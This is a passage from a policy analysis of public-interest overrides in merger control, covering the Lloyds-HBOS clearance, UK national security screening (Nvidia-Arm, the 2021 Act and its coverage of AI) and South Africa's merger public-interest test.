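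The business secretary, John Hutton, gave the OFT an intervention notice the same day. In it, he said financial stability ought to be a permitted ground for intervention and asked for a report by 24 October. That day, the chancellor, Alistair Darling, told BBC radio that the government had decided to "waive the competition requirements" for the two banks and would not revisit the decision. Darling had no legal power to do this, because under the Act only the business secretary could make the decision, and only after the OFT had reported.

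Mandelson replaced Hutton in early October. The government laid the order adding the new ground before Parliament on 7 October. The Lords approved it on the 16th and the Commons on the 22nd, and it came into force on the 24th. The Department for Business Enterprise and Regulatory Reform's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Enterprise Act 2002* (2008) argued that a bank failure can spread through lending between banks and a loss of public confidence, so it can cost the economy more than the failure of another business of similar size.

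The case changed substantially while Parliament was considering the order. On 8 October the Treasury announced a £500 billion rescue package for the banks. Five days later it said it would invest £37 billion in Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), Lloyds and HBOS, but Lloyds and HBOS would receive money only if they merged. Lloyds also cut its offer for each HBOS share from 0.83 to 0.605 of a Lloyds share.

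### What the competition authority found

In *Anticipated acquisition by Lloyds TSB plc of HBOS plc* (2008), its report of 24 October, the Office of Fair Trading found possible harm in three markets:

| Market | Combined share | Where it found a realistic prospect of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Personal current accounts | 33% in Great Britain, 40–50% in Scotland | Nationally and in local areas |
| Banking for small and medium-sized businesses | 20–30% in Great Britain, 40–50% in Scotland | In Scotland and possibly in local areas elsewhere |
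| Mortgages | 20–30% in Great Britain | Nationally, though the case was more marginal |

It had no competition concerns about savings, personal loans, credit cards, insurance or the other areas in which the banks overlapped.

The main worry about current accounts was that most customers never switch. Suppose a bank has ten million such customers and wants to attract another 100,000 with a better interest rate. If it can't restrict that rate to newcomers, it has to pay the ten million more as well. The more customers it has who will stay anyway, the less it gains from competing for others. The merger would add HBOS's customers to Lloyds's own, and would also remove HBOS as a competitor, which had been one of the two main challengers to Britain's four largest banks.

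These findings were provisional. A "realistic prospect" of harm can be less than 50% likely, and the OFT thought it "by no means a foregone conclusion" that the Competition Commission would agree after a 24-week investigation. The OFT did not receive the banks' informal submission until 3 October, and it didn't have time to measure local competition.

The OFT also had to ask what would happen to HBOS without the merger. The banks argued that the government would never let HBOS fail, and the OFT agreed. It expected the state to support HBOS for a while and then either restore its independence or sell it to a buyer that raised no competition concerns. It thought HBOS might be weaker at first but would later be a significant competitor again.

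### The case for stability

Three public bodies were then responsible for financial stability: the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks. All three told the OFT that the merger should go ahead without a referral.

The Bank of England argued that HBOS was too important to the financial system to be left in a weak state. HBOS had a balance sheet of £681 billion, and its share price had fallen from 963p in July 2007 to 154p on 9 October 2008. Lloyds had better assets and depended less on wholesale funding. The Bank thought that announcing the merger had already slowed the loss of confidence in HBOS, and that its delay or failure could undermine confidence in the government's wider rescue. The FSA confirmed that HBOS had no other credible bidder and argued that Lloyds was best placed to act quickly. The Treasury expected the merged bank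 to have more capital, a broader business and a better credit rating than HBOS alone.

These bodies had information that no outsider could match, but they were also judging a deal the government had promoted. The Treasury had made its capital conditional on the merger, which made an independent HBOS look weaker than it needed to be. It told the OFT not to assume that the banks could get the money on the same terms if they stayed separate. The Bank's point about confidence was strong partly because ministers had already publicly endorsed the merger, so a refusal would have come as a shock.

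The consumer groups Which? and Consumer Focus accepted that the merger might be necessary. Consumer Focus thought it might have been better to support HBOS as an independent bank, and worried that the merger could set a precedent for other industries. Which? wanted assurances on competition, such as binding undertakings. A rival insurer argued that the minister should permit no more harm to competition than stability strictly required. German law sets a similar limit, but the British Act does not.

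Lloyds offered no undertakings. The banks said remedies might distract them from returning to normal and could cause Lloyds to withdraw. The OFT thought it might have been possible to devise remedies with more time and "more willing engagement by the parties". Lloyds had also made its offer conditional on no referral, so Mandelson would have put the deal at risk by asking for a full inquiry.

Mandelson spoke to the head of the OFT, received a letter from Darling and met officials on 30 October before deciding to clear the merger. When he announced the decision the next day, he acknowledged the competition concerns but said that letting the merger proceed would, on balance, best serve the public interest, The Independent's *Mandelson approves Lloyds-TSB merger* reported. He attached no conditions to protect competition. The banks did promise to keep competitively priced mortgages and small-business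 loans available at 2007 levels for three years, but they made that promise in return for the state's capital.

### The Merger Action Group's challenge

A group of business people and bank customers in Scotland, the Merger Action Group, applied to the Tribunal on 28 November, the last possible day. HBOS shareholders were due to vote on 12 December. The Tribunal heard the case on 8 and 9 December and dismissed it on the 10th.

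In *Merger Action Group v Secretary of State for Business* (2008), the Competition Appeal Tribunal first considered whether the group could bring the case. The government and the banks said the group's members were no different from millions of other bank customers. The Tribunal called their standing "borderline" but accepted it because of the exceptional circumstances and the strong feeling in Scotland. It didn't want to restrict such challenges to people with a more immediate stake, such as competitors. This approach to standing is more generous than the rule Germany has had since 2017.

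The group mainly argued that Mandelson had never really had a choice. The law requires a minister with a discretionary power to exercise it personally, and a court can quash a decision made on someone else's orders. Darling and the prime minister, Gordon Brown, had both spoken as if the matter was settled. The group also said that Mandelson had played down the OFT's findings and given too little attention to the state rescue as an alternative way to save HBOS.

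The Tribunal accepted that the government had been "very much in favour" of the merger and had committed itself to changing the law, but it judged Mandelson's decision by how he had reached it. A senior official said in a witness statement that officials had told Mandelson the OFT's competition findings were binding, set out the views on both sides and discussed the options. The group's lawyer, Ian Forrester, did not dispute this. The Tribunal pointed out that the group's argument could succeed only if the whole process had been an elaborate sham. It also found that Mandelson had considered the state rescue. The Treasury, the Bank and the FSA had advised that the merger was still necessary alongside the rescue, and the Tribunal did not ask whether they were right.

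This result was probably correct on the evidence, but it shows how little this kind of review can achieve. A minister who receives balanced advice, keeps a record of it and says the right things to Parliament will usually survive a challenge, whatever colleagues have said on the radio. Poor records were part of the German minister's problem in the EDEKA case.

### Was the power meant only to stop mergers?

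The blog Head of Legal had raised a more basic objection on 23 September, before the order reached Parliament. It argued that Parliament had meant the procedure for mergers that the competition authorities might clear but ministers wanted to prevent, for example because of national security. It said that using the procedure to allow a merger those authorities might block was arguably an abuse, and that the order adding the new ground might exceed the minister's powers.

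Earlier cases seemed to support this view. According to the Department for Business Enterprise and Regulatory Reform, ministers had used the power seven times by October 2008. Five cases concerned national security in defence mergers, one concerned the media, and one was Lloyds–HBOS. The media case was about the broadcaster BSkyB's stake in its rival ITV, and the intervention went against BSkyB. Lloyds–HBOS was the first case in which ministers clearly used the power to approve a merger despite competition concerns.

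The wording of the Act supports the government's decision to clear the merger on a new public-interest ground. Under section 45(6), a loss of competition counts against the public interest "unless it is justified" by a relevant ground. Those words would seem to have no purpose if a ground could only be used to stop a merger. The Act also expressly lets a new ground apply to cases already under review.

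The Tribunal did not have to settle the question. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Summary of Application under Section 120 of the Enterprise Act 2002* (2008) records that the group originally complained, among other things, that the exception was "freshly inserted" to avoid the normal test. But at the hearing Forrester accepted that the minister was entitled to intervene, and the group did not challenge the notice, the new ground or the order. The Tribunal noted only that Parliament had foreseen that a new ground might be needed during a merger. The objection is weak as a reading of the Act but stronger as a complaint about fairness, because the government changed the rules for one deal after deciding that it wanted the deal.

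### What happened to the merged bank

The merger took effect in January 2009, and the state became the largest shareholder of the new Lloyds Banking Group with 43.4%. In its decision on the merger, the Irish competition authority (CCPC, 2017) gave almost exactly this figure for the state's stake if existing shareholders bought none of the new shares. HBOS turned out to have lost £10.8 billion before tax in 2008. By the time the state sold its last Lloyds shares in May 2017, it had invested £20.3 billion and recovered about £21.2 billion, including dividends, a small profit before the government's borrowing costs.

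The European Commission approved the state aid in November 2009 on condition that Lloyds sell a retail bank with at least 600 branches and 4.6% of the current account market. The sale took much longer than planned. A deal with the Co-operative Group fell through in April 2013, so Lloyds set up the branches as a separate bank, TSB, and floated it on the stock market in 2014. This created a new competitor, but more than five years after the merger had removed a much bigger one. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and agreed in July 2025 to sell it to Santander, one of Britain's larger banks.

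Later official inquiries found that competition in retail banking was weak. In 2011 the Independent Commission on Banking, which the government set up after the crisis, wanted the branch sale to produce a stronger challenger. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority found that the older and larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers, and that only about 3% of personal customers switched banks in a year. These findings fit the OFT's prediction, but they don't prove that the merger weakened competition. The OFT had found much the same reluctance to switch in a study earlier in 2008, when HBOS was still independent.

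### Would HBOS have survived without the merger?

Whether clearing the merger was justified depends on what would have happened without it. If HBOS had collapsed in October 2008, the damage would probably have been far greater than anything the OFT feared, but almost nobody thought the government would allow that. The realistic alternative was for the state to put capital into HBOS or nationalise it, as it had nationalised the mortgage lender Northern Rock that February. The government's impact assessment for the new ground considered only two options, doing nothing and a merger, and put no figure on the costs or benefits of either. The assessment was signed off just before the Treasury announced the wider rescue, and it should have included state capital or nationalisation as an option.

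RBS, which was larger than HBOS and also close to collapse, survived on state capital without merging. Two troubled banks can differ in many ways, and the RBS rescue cost taxpayers dearly, but it shows that a merger wasn't the only way to keep a large British bank open.

The Bank of England's emergency loans to HBOS are also evidence that the merger alone was not a solution. The Bank began lending in secret on 1 October, two weeks after the merger was announced, and the loans peaked at £25.4 billion in mid-November, after Mandelson had cleared the deal. The public didn't learn of them until a year later. HBOS would not have needed so much help if the promise of a stronger partner had restored confidence in it.

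The merger may still have been valuable in the first weeks. On 18 September the government had no general rescue ready, and the announcement gave depositors and lenders a reason not to abandon HBOS at once. Lloyds also brought its own capital, and a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that HBOS's bad loans would have made it insolvent without outside help. So the merger probably gave the government more time and reduced what the state had to risk at the start. The case for it was much weaker by 31 October, when the government had capital available and could have offered it to HBOS alone.

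### Deciding in an emergency

The procedure was fast. The OFT had about three weeks to review the banks' submission, and the Tribunal gave a fully reasoned judgment within two weeks. Forrester and Mahoney, who had acted for the losing side, still praised the Tribunal's speed and credited its full-time staff and flexible rules. But they had received hundreds of pages of government evidence one working day before the hearing. Existing institutions can work this quickly, though they will miss things.

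Ministers have to rely on expert bodies in an emergency, and Mandelson would have been reckless to ignore the Bank of England. But no expert from outside the rescue examined the Bank's advice, which was a weakness. An independent panel with access to the confidential figures could have spent even a week assessing whether state capital would stabilise HBOS without the merger. Independent review matters more when the danger is technical and most of the evidence is secret, as it might be in an AI emergency.

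No legislature can foresee every danger, so it is useful to be able to add a ground during a case. Parliament also had to vote, which gave the change more legitimacy than a minister's decision alone. But by the time the Lords approved the order, the government had publicly backed the merger and made billions of pounds conditional on it. Members could hardly refuse without causing some of the instability they wanted to prevent. The department consulted nobody outside government and set no expiry date for the ground, which is still in the Act.

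The worst mismatch was that a permanent merger was approved to deal with a temporary danger. The government always meant to sell its bank shares once the crisis was over, but nobody planned to separate Lloyds and HBOS again. Much of the harm the OFT predicted would come in the medium and long term, after the reason for accepting it had gone. Mandelson told the Lords that he did not envisage a review after one, two or three years. He could at least have asked Lloyds to commit to selling a set number of branches once markets had recovered. The European Commission later imposed a similar requirement, but only because Lloyds had taken public money. If it had not, a British authority would have had to open a new investigation into the whole banking market to force a sale.

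## How does Britain stop or reshape deals on national security grounds?

A British minister can stop an acquisition, undo it or attach conditions to it if it creates a risk to national security, even when it does no harm to competition. Until January 2022 this power was part of the Enterprise Act, and ministers used it mainly to obtain promises from the buyers of defence companies. It now has its own statute, under which the government reviewed more than 1,200 deals in the year to March 2026 and made nine final orders. The power covers small companies and even single pieces of software, but only when somebody acquires them, so it does not apply to a company that builds a dangerous AI system itself.

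### National security as a public-interest ground

When the Enterprise Act's merger rules took effect in 2003, national security was the only ground in section 58, according to the explanatory note to *The Enterprise Act 2002 (Protection of Legitimate Interests) Order 2003* (2003). Parliament specified that national security includes public security but didn't otherwise define it, and the courts have read the term broadly. A minister raised it by issuing an intervention notice, the same procedure used in Lloyds–HBOS. The competition authority claimed no expertise in security, so the Ministry of Defence or another department advised the minister directly.

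The size of the target limited the power more than the meaning of "security" did. With a few exceptions, mainly for defence contractors and the media, a minister could intervene only if the target had a UK turnover above £70 million or the merger created or increased a share of at least 25% in the supply of some product. A start-up with an important invention and few customers could easily fall below both thresholds. According to the explanatory notes to the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2021), the government cut the turnover threshold to £1 million for military goods, computer processors and quantum technology in 2018, and for AI, cryptographic authentication and advanced materials in July 2020.

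Ministers intervened on security grounds eight times between 2004 and 2018 and four times in 2019, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Government Prohibits Acquisition of UK Supplier of Military Aircraft Components* (2020). Most of the targets were defence suppliers. None of the first eight deals failed because of the intervention. The buyer usually gave undertakings to keep certain capabilities in Britain and protect classified information.

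In two of the 2019 cases, the buyers of Cobham, a defence and aerospace group, and Inmarsat, a satellite company, gave undertakings and completed their purchases. Cobham's new owner, the American private equity firm Advent, had to warn the Ministry of Defence before selling any part of the business (Skadden, 2020). This gave the government time to examine the next buyer, but it didn't oblige Advent to keep Cobham together. Advent began selling large parts of it within about a year.

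The other two deals collapsed. Gardner Aerospace, a parts maker with a Chinese parent, wanted to buy Impcross, which made components for military aircraft. Impcross had UK revenues of about £9 million, so the minister could intervene only because of the lower 2018 threshold. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) saw no competition problem, since the two companies made different parts. The Ministry of Defence inspected Impcross's sites, commissioned expert analysis and concluded that the purchase would endanger sensitive information, skills and manufacturing capability.

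On 16 March 2020 the minister told the companies that he was inclined to order an in-depth inquiry, and Gardner said it was no longer pursuing the deal. He still wanted a formal promise, and he accepted one in September, according to the business department's notice *Anticipated acquisition of Impcross Ltd by Gardner Aerospace Holdings Ltd* (BEIS, 2020). Gardner could not buy shares in Impcross for a year without the government's consent, and had to report any talks between the two companies for another year after that. Aerostar, which controlled Gardner's parent, dropped its own bid for another British supplier, Mettis Aerospace, soon after the government issued an intervention notice, and did not have to make any promise.

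Cleary Gottlieb counts both deals as effectively prohibited, though the minister never had to issue a prohibition order. The buyers gave up because they faced a likely 24-week inquiry and the Ministry of Defence was already opposed.

### Nvidia's bid for Arm

The Enterprise Act case most closely related to AI began on 13 September 2020, when Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, for $40 billion. Nvidia supplied more than 90% of data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI models. Arm, a British company, designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, including many of Nvidia's competitors.

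Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, gave the CMA an intervention notice on national security grounds on 19 April 2021. The CMA's *NVIDIA* (2021), a summary of the report it delivered to him in July, explains how Nvidia's merger with Arm could harm competition. After the merger, a rival building a data-centre processor on an Arm design would depend on a competitor for an essential input. Nvidia could refuse the licence, raise the price or give the rival a worse version than its own engineers received. It could also make its GPUs work less well with other companies' Arm-based chips, so that customers bought everything from Nvidia.

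The CMA thought Nvidia could do this, because chipmakers had few alternatives to Arm, and that it would profit from doing so. It found a realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition in chips for data centres, connected devices, cars and games consoles. Nvidia offered to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone on equal terms. The CMA rejected the offer because it doubted that anyone could write such a promise precisely enough, or police it in such fast-changing markets.

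Dowden's successor, Nadine Dorries, referred the deal for an in-depth inquiry on 16 November 2021, on both competition and security grounds. In DCMS's *Proposed acquisition of ARM Ltd by NVIDIA Corporation* (2021), her department's letter to Nvidia, she listed five possible risks to national security:

- Less competition might weaken the incentive to innovate and reduce the diversity of products, making them less secure.
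- It might hinder the secure development of alternatives to Arm's instruction set, the basic commands that a processor understands.
- It might make the market less neutral and leave suppliers with less reason to put security first.
- Regulatory processes might change how Arm's subsidiaries were governed and raise doubts about the origin of its designs.
- Britain might lose some of its ability to develop and run defence systems that use Arm technology.

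An independent CMA panel then had at least 24 weeks to decide whether the merger was more likely than not to operate against the public interest. The panel published its plan for the inquiry, *Anticipated acquisition by NVIDIA Corporation of Arm Limited* (2021), but at the government's request it removed the whole section on how the merger might harm security. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal on 8 February 2022, before the main hearings. iClarified's *NVIDIA Abandons $40 Billion Acquisition of Arm Over 'Significant Regulatory Challenges'* (2022) reports that they cited "significant regulatory challenges" and that the US Federal Trade Commission had sued in December.

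Competition law would probably have stopped the deal by itself. The CMA had already found in July that the merger needed an in-depth inquiry on competition grounds. If Dorries had dropped the security ground, she would have returned the case to the CMA to continue on competition grounds alone, as the CMA (2021) explained that August. The American lawsuit was also about competition.

The security ground gave the final decision in the British case to a minister and added two risks that didn't depend on competition, so she could have blocked the merger even if the panel had found no harm to rivals. It also slowed the case, since almost four months passed between the CMA's report and the referral. But Dorries was still bound by the competition findings, and could not settle the security concerns with undertakings while the competition problem remained.

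The first three risks complicate the case for using a security power to reduce competition in AI. Dorries expected more competition to produce safer chips, whereas developers who favour a joint slowdown say that competition makes them less careful. Both can be true, because customers may reward secure chips but not a delay in releasing a powerful model. A minister considering a merger of two AI developers would have to decide which effect was stronger, with no guidance from the term "national security".

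### Why the power moved to a separate Act

The government began reviewing the Enterprise Act power in 2016. BEIS's *National Security and Investment Bill* (2020), the impact assessment for the new law, gives the main reasons for replacing that power. The old thresholds measured the size of a business, but the danger depended on what a buyer could do with it. Purchases of a single machine or a piece of intellectual property usually escaped review. Companies also had no simple way to ask in advance whether a deal would raise national security concerns.

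BEIS also treated the danger as an externality. The whole country is harmed if a sale weakens its defences, so the market will allow too many risky deals. This reasoning doesn't establish how many deals a government should stop. BEIS estimated that the new system would cost an average of about £49 million a year but did not quantify the benefit.

The first detailed proposals, in 2018, relied on companies to notify deals voluntarily. The government made notification compulsory in the most sensitive industries after the COVID-19 pandemic, which it feared would leave strategically important companies short of money and cheap to buy. The new Act became law on 29 April 2021, ten days after Dowden's notice on Arm. It replaced the old security ground on 4 January 2022, but Nvidia's bid finished under the old rules.

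### How the 2021 Act works

A buyer must now notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does certain work in any of 17 sensitive areas. It must notify again before passing 50% or reaching 75%. If the buyer completes the deal without approval, the deal is void and the buyer may have committed a crime.

For other deals, notification is voluntary, but the minister can "call in" a deal for a full assessment. To do so, the minister must reasonably suspect that somebody has gained control of a company or asset, or is about to, and that this may create a risk to national security. Control includes material influence over a company's policy, which an investor can have with well under 25% of the votes. Assets include source code, algorithms and trade secrets, so the sale of a trained AI model could qualify even if the company that made it stayed independent.

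AI is one of the 17 areas, but the 2021 definition doesn't cover all of it. The definition covers companies that research AI, or develop products that use it, for any of three purposes: identifying or tracking things and people, advanced robotics, or cyber security. The developer of a general-purpose model would probably have to notify, since such models can find flaws in software. But the definition is older than ChatGPT and fits these companies badly.

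In July 2025 the government proposed to cover AI development more directly, including work that creates or improves AI capabilities, and to exclude businesses that only use off-the-shelf AI internally. Some respondents thought the draft still covered routine business activities, and some suggested a threshold based on computing power.

The government answered them in March 2026 in its *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). It decided to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and to exclude most that only use them. Its list of changes contained no computing threshold. The government also confirmed a separate, deliberately broad category for semiconductors and planned to put the new rules before Parliament later in the year.

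HFW's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024) explains that before making a final order, the minister must conclude that a national security risk is more likely than not to exist. This is easier than proving that harm is likely. If a buyer has a one-in-twenty chance of passing a weapon design to a hostile state, the minister can be nearly certain that a risk exists. The order must also be necessary and proportionate. It can prohibit a deal, unwind a completed one or impose conditions. By contrast, at the first stage of an Enterprise Act case, the minister had to rely on the companies to offer undertakings.

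Section 31 of the 2021 Act lets the minister direct the CMA to use its merger powers in a particular way, or not to use them, when this is necessary and proportionate to deal with a security risk. The obvious purpose is to avoid contradictory decisions. For example, if the CMA wanted a merged company to sell a laboratory, the minister could prevent a sale to a dangerous buyer. In principle, the minister might also use section 31 to stop the CMA from blocking a merger, so a law designed to block deals would also contain a narrow override for clearing them.

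### What the government has done with it

The government's 2020 forecast, which Helmsley Partners' *The UK's National Security and Investment Bill* summarises, has been fairly accurate. The later figures come from Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) and Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). Each year runs from April to March.

| | Forecast per year | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
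|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,000–1,800 | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Call-ins for full assessment | 70–95 | 56 | 60 |
| Cleared after call-in | – | 35 | 44 |
| Final orders | about 10 | 17 | 9 |
| Buyers who withdrew after call-in | – | 5 | 4 |

One of the nine orders in 2025–26 prohibited a deal, and the other eight imposed conditions, such as security requirements for information, sites and staff, according to White & Case's *UK FDI*. Six of the 60 call-ins concerned deals that nobody had notified. Mills & Reeve report that buyers with links to Britain accounted for 52% of call-ins and five of the nine orders, so the Act covers more than foreign investment. They also report that the government identified 42 possible offences of completing a deal without approval but imposed no penalties.

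Fewer than 1% of reviewed deals ended in an order. Macfarlanes' *More screenings, but fewer interventions* raises the question of whether the government is seeing fewer risky deals. The government may also be making too many harmless companies notify, or the Act may discourage the worst buyers from trying. The annual figures are not enough to tell which of these explanations are right.

The best-known orders relevant to AI concern chips. In July 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, a deal that did not involve the sale of a business. That November it ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory Nexperia had taken over in 2021. Nexperia later sold the factory to Vishay, an American company. In November 2024 the government ordered another Chinese-controlled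 buyer to sell its 80.2% stake in FTDI, a chip designer in Glasgow.

In Newport the factory changed owners as the government wanted, but outsiders can't judge how much safer this made Britain. The government has to publish a notice when it makes a final order but need not publish anything about a deal before then, according to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). It can leave sensitive details out of the notice. The annual report has no substantive commentary on individual decisions, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report*. Outsiders can learn far more about a German minister's reasons for letting EDEKA buy supermarkets.

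Courts can see more evidence than the public but give ministers wide discretion. A buyer normally has 28 days to seek judicial review, which, as in Lloyds–HBOS, covers only whether the decision was lawful. The court can hear secret evidence in a session closed to the buyer. LetterOne, an investment company whose owners included sanctioned Russian businessmen, challenged an order to sell Upp, a small British broadband company. The High Court rejected the challenge in November 2024.

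This secrecy is partly unavoidable, because an enemy might learn from a full explanation what the government knows or which weakness to exploit. But the secrecy also means a minister could use the Act to protect a favoured company, and competitors would struggle to prove it.

### Dangerous buyers and dangerous owners

Suppose a company with poor security wants to buy a British developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon. The CMA might have no reason to object. The minister could read a classified assessment of the model, call in the deal and make approval conditional on strict controls over who can copy the model, without anyone having to show that theft was likely. The minister could also keep checking on the buyer, which the German minister may not do. The Act suits such a case better than anything in German or British competition law.

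The government has mostly worried about who the buyer is and whom it might help, and HFW note that the minister considers the buyer's affiliations to hostile parties. A careless buyer with no such ties would be a less familiar problem. The courts read national security broadly, so it could probably include the risk of a serious AI accident, but a minister would have to extend the usual reasoning to intervene on that basis.

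A larger difficulty is that these powers depend on an acquisition. When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, DeepMind had almost no turnover, so the Enterprise Act thresholds would have made a security intervention very difficult. Had the 2021 Act been in force, a minister could have called in the deal and imposed conditions, but would have had to work out in 2014 which dangers to guard against. Google DeepMind has since developed far more powerful systems without changing owners. Training a new model is not an acquisition, however dangerous the model may be, so it doesn't give the minister another chance to intervene. The same applies to a developer that has never sold a controlling stake.

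Parliament can give ministers power over existing owners. In April 2025 it passed an emergency law in a single day to keep the blast furnaces running at British Steel, which had a Chinese owner. According to LexBlog, the law lets the government direct how a company uses its steelmaking assets if production has stopped or may stop, and take control of them if necessary. A similar law for AI would more often have to stop work than keep it going, and officials would need to know what was happening inside a developer before it tried to sell anything.

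## How does South Africa weigh the public interest in every merger?

South Africa's competition authorities must decide whether public-interest grounds justify each merger they review, even if it does no harm to competition. Section 12A of the Competition Act lists five grounds, including employment and black ownership, and an independent tribunal decides the largest cases. These grounds can be used to approve a merger that harms competition or to block one that does not. The authorities have mainly used them to obtain promises of jobs, investment and shares from companies whose mergers raised few competition concerns. Some of those promises, especially on ownership, probably changed what the companies did, but others may have described what they already planned to do.

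### Two questions about the same merger

The authority begins with competition. It asks whether the merger is likely to lessen competition substantially and, if so, whether gains in technology or efficiency would outweigh the harm. Those gains count only if the companies probably couldn't achieve them without merging. Whatever the result, the authority must then decide whether the merger "can or cannot be justified on substantial public interest grounds". According to the Competition Commission's *Revised Public Interest Guidelines Relating to Merger Control* (2024), which reprint the section, it must consider the merger's effect on:

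- a particular industrial sector or region
- employment
- the ability of small and medium-sized businesses, and of firms that historically disadvantaged people own or control, to enter a market, take part in it or expand
- the ability of national industries to compete in international markets
- the spread of ownership, in particular whether historically disadvantaged people and workers come to own more of the firms in the market

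The Act defines historically disadvantaged people as those who suffered unfair racial discrimination before the country's first democratic constitution took effect. In everyday use, the term means black South Africans, including those whom apartheid law classified as Coloured or Indian.

The two halves of the test can point in different directions:

| | Public interest favours the merger | Public interest counts against it |
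|---|---|---|
| **No substantial harm to competition** | Approval | Conditions, or prohibition if no condition would help |
| **Substantial harm to competition** | Approval possible if the public benefit outweighs the harm | Prohibition, unless conditions solve both problems |

So one section contains both a blocking override and a clearing override. The authorities have used the blocking override constantly but have hardly ever used the clearing one. In its note for the OECD's *Efficiencies in Merger Control* (2025), South Africa reported that it had never approved an anticompetitive merger on public-interest grounds. The nearest case was the steelmaker Iscor's takeover of Saldanha Steel, a failing firm that was important to its region's economy. The public interest favoured that merger, but the authorities also found that it did no substantial harm to competition, since Saldanha would otherwise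 have closed. The note suggests that an anticompetitive merger is likely to cause permanent harm, and that the authorities can often remove the harm by attaching conditions to their approval.

The Act has included a public-interest test since 1998, four years after the end of apartheid. Parliament strengthened it with a 2018 amending act, which the president signed in February 2019. The amendments added the ownership ground and widened the one on small and black-owned firms. They also made explicit that the authority must assess the public interest whatever it has found about competition. The Competition Commission now calls the two assessments "equal in status". Section 12A covers only mergers, and the Act deals with agreements between rivals through separate exemptions.

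### Who decides

The Competition Commission investigates mergers and decides the small and intermediate ones itself. For large mergers, it makes a recommendation and the Competition Tribunal, which works much like a court, decides. In October 2026, for example, the Commission recommended that the Tribunal approve the mobile operator MTN's purchase of IHS, which owns phone towers. According to ITWeb's *MTN's IHS takeover deal gets CompCom approval* (2026), the Commission proposed conditions to protect jobs and black ownership, and others to stop MTN from favouring itself over other users of the towers.

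Companies can appeal from the Tribunal to the Competition Appeal Court and sometimes on to the Constitutional Court. The trade, industry and competition minister doesn't decide mergers but can take part in a case on public-interest grounds and, since the 2018 amendments, can also appeal. The merging companies must notify their workers' unions, which can take part too. Rivals need the Tribunal's permission to take part, and the rules for granting it are still disputed. The retailer Lewis took its attempt to intervene in one merger to the Constitutional Court (*Case CCT 315/25*).

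South Africa considers the public interest automatically when it reviews a merger, so nobody needs political access to raise the question. In Germany the companies have to apply for an override, and in Britain a minister has to intervene. South Africa does not review every merger, because companies normally have to notify only those above certain financial thresholds. The government raised those thresholds from 1 May 2026, according to Webber Wentzel's *Amendment of the Small Merger Guidelines* (2026).

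### Walmart and the local suppliers

In 2010 the American retailer Walmart offered to buy 51% of Massmart, a South African group of discount and wholesale chains. Walmart had no shops in the country, so the purchase would not remove a competitor, and the Commission recommended approval without conditions. Unions and several ministers feared that Walmart could use its worldwide purchasing network to replace South African goods with imports. They were also concerned about its reputation for resisting unions.

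The Tribunal approved the deal in May 2011 with conditions the companies had offered. They promised to make no merger-related job cuts for two years, to respect existing union agreements and to set up a R100 million fund to help local suppliers. (A rand was worth about 12 US cents at the end of 2011 and about 6 cents at the end of 2025.) Three ministers and the main shop workers' union thought this was too little and went to the Appeal Court.

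The court let the merger stand but strengthened the conditions. It found a link between the coming merger and Massmart's dismissal of 503 workers in 2010, and ordered the company to take them back. It also asked three economists, including the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, to advise on the fund. It then more than doubled the fund, to about R240 million over five years.

The 503 reinstatements are some of the best evidence that a South African condition changed an outcome, because the workers had already lost their jobs. The supplier fund is harder to judge. It gave some producers money and training, but a farmer who lost a supermarket contract to an importer might have got nothing. The ban on job cuts was also short, and had long expired when Massmart closed its electronics chain, DionWired, in 2020. The closure may have had nothing to do with Walmart's purchase nine years earlier, and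 that uncertainty is part of why such conditions are hard to judge.

The Commission's current guidelines are stricter. They suggest a ban on job cuts for at least three years or a minimum headcount for up to five. They also presume that any cuts between the start of merger talks and one year after completion result from the merger, unless the companies prove otherwise. Without this presumption, a seller could dismiss staff just before a deal to make itself more attractive, and the buyer could deny responsibility for the cuts.

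A company can still justify job losses, but it has to show a rational link between its reasons and the number of jobs it wants to cut, give the workers full information and identify an equally weighty public benefit. The Commission took these requirements largely from the Tribunal's 2010 decision on the merger of two insurers, Metropolitan and Momentum. The Commission may accept, for instance, that the merger would save a failing firm, or that it would lower prices for customers and that the savings depend on the job cuts.

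### Burger King and the 68% stake

The first big test of the new ownership ground was the proposed sale of Burger King South Africa. In 2021 Grand Parade Investments, a South African company with mostly black shareholders, agreed to sell the business and a meat plant to a fund run by ECP, a foreign private equity firm. The deal raised no competition concerns, but the Commission prohibited it solely because it would have cut the stake that historically disadvantaged people held in Burger King South Africa from 68% to zero.

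The companies then negotiated. Later that year the Tribunal approved the sale after they promised to invest at least R500 million, open more restaurants, employ more people and buy more from local suppliers. They also agreed to set up a share scheme for employees and to sell the meat plant separately.

None of this restored the 68% stake. The settlement mainly exchanged black ownership for investment and jobs, which was arguably a good bargain for people looking for work. It is less clear that the test protected black shareholders, because they wanted to sell. A company is worth less to its owners if they may not sell to the highest bidder, and if that risk applies mainly to black-owned companies, investors will pay less for their shares. The Commission reasonably answered that ownership will never become more equal if every successful black-owned business ends up with a foreign buyer. It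 is difficult both to let black investors profit from selling and to keep black people among the country's owners.

### Vodacom, Maziv and the two halves of the test

In November 2021 Vodacom, one of South Africa's two largest mobile operators, said it wanted to buy 30% of Maziv, with an option to go up to 40%. Maziv owns two big fibre networks. Vumatel connects homes, and Dark Fibre Africa leases lines to businesses and other network operators. Vodacom would pay R6 billion into Maziv and R4.2 billion to its owner, CIVH, and would also transfer some of its own fibre.

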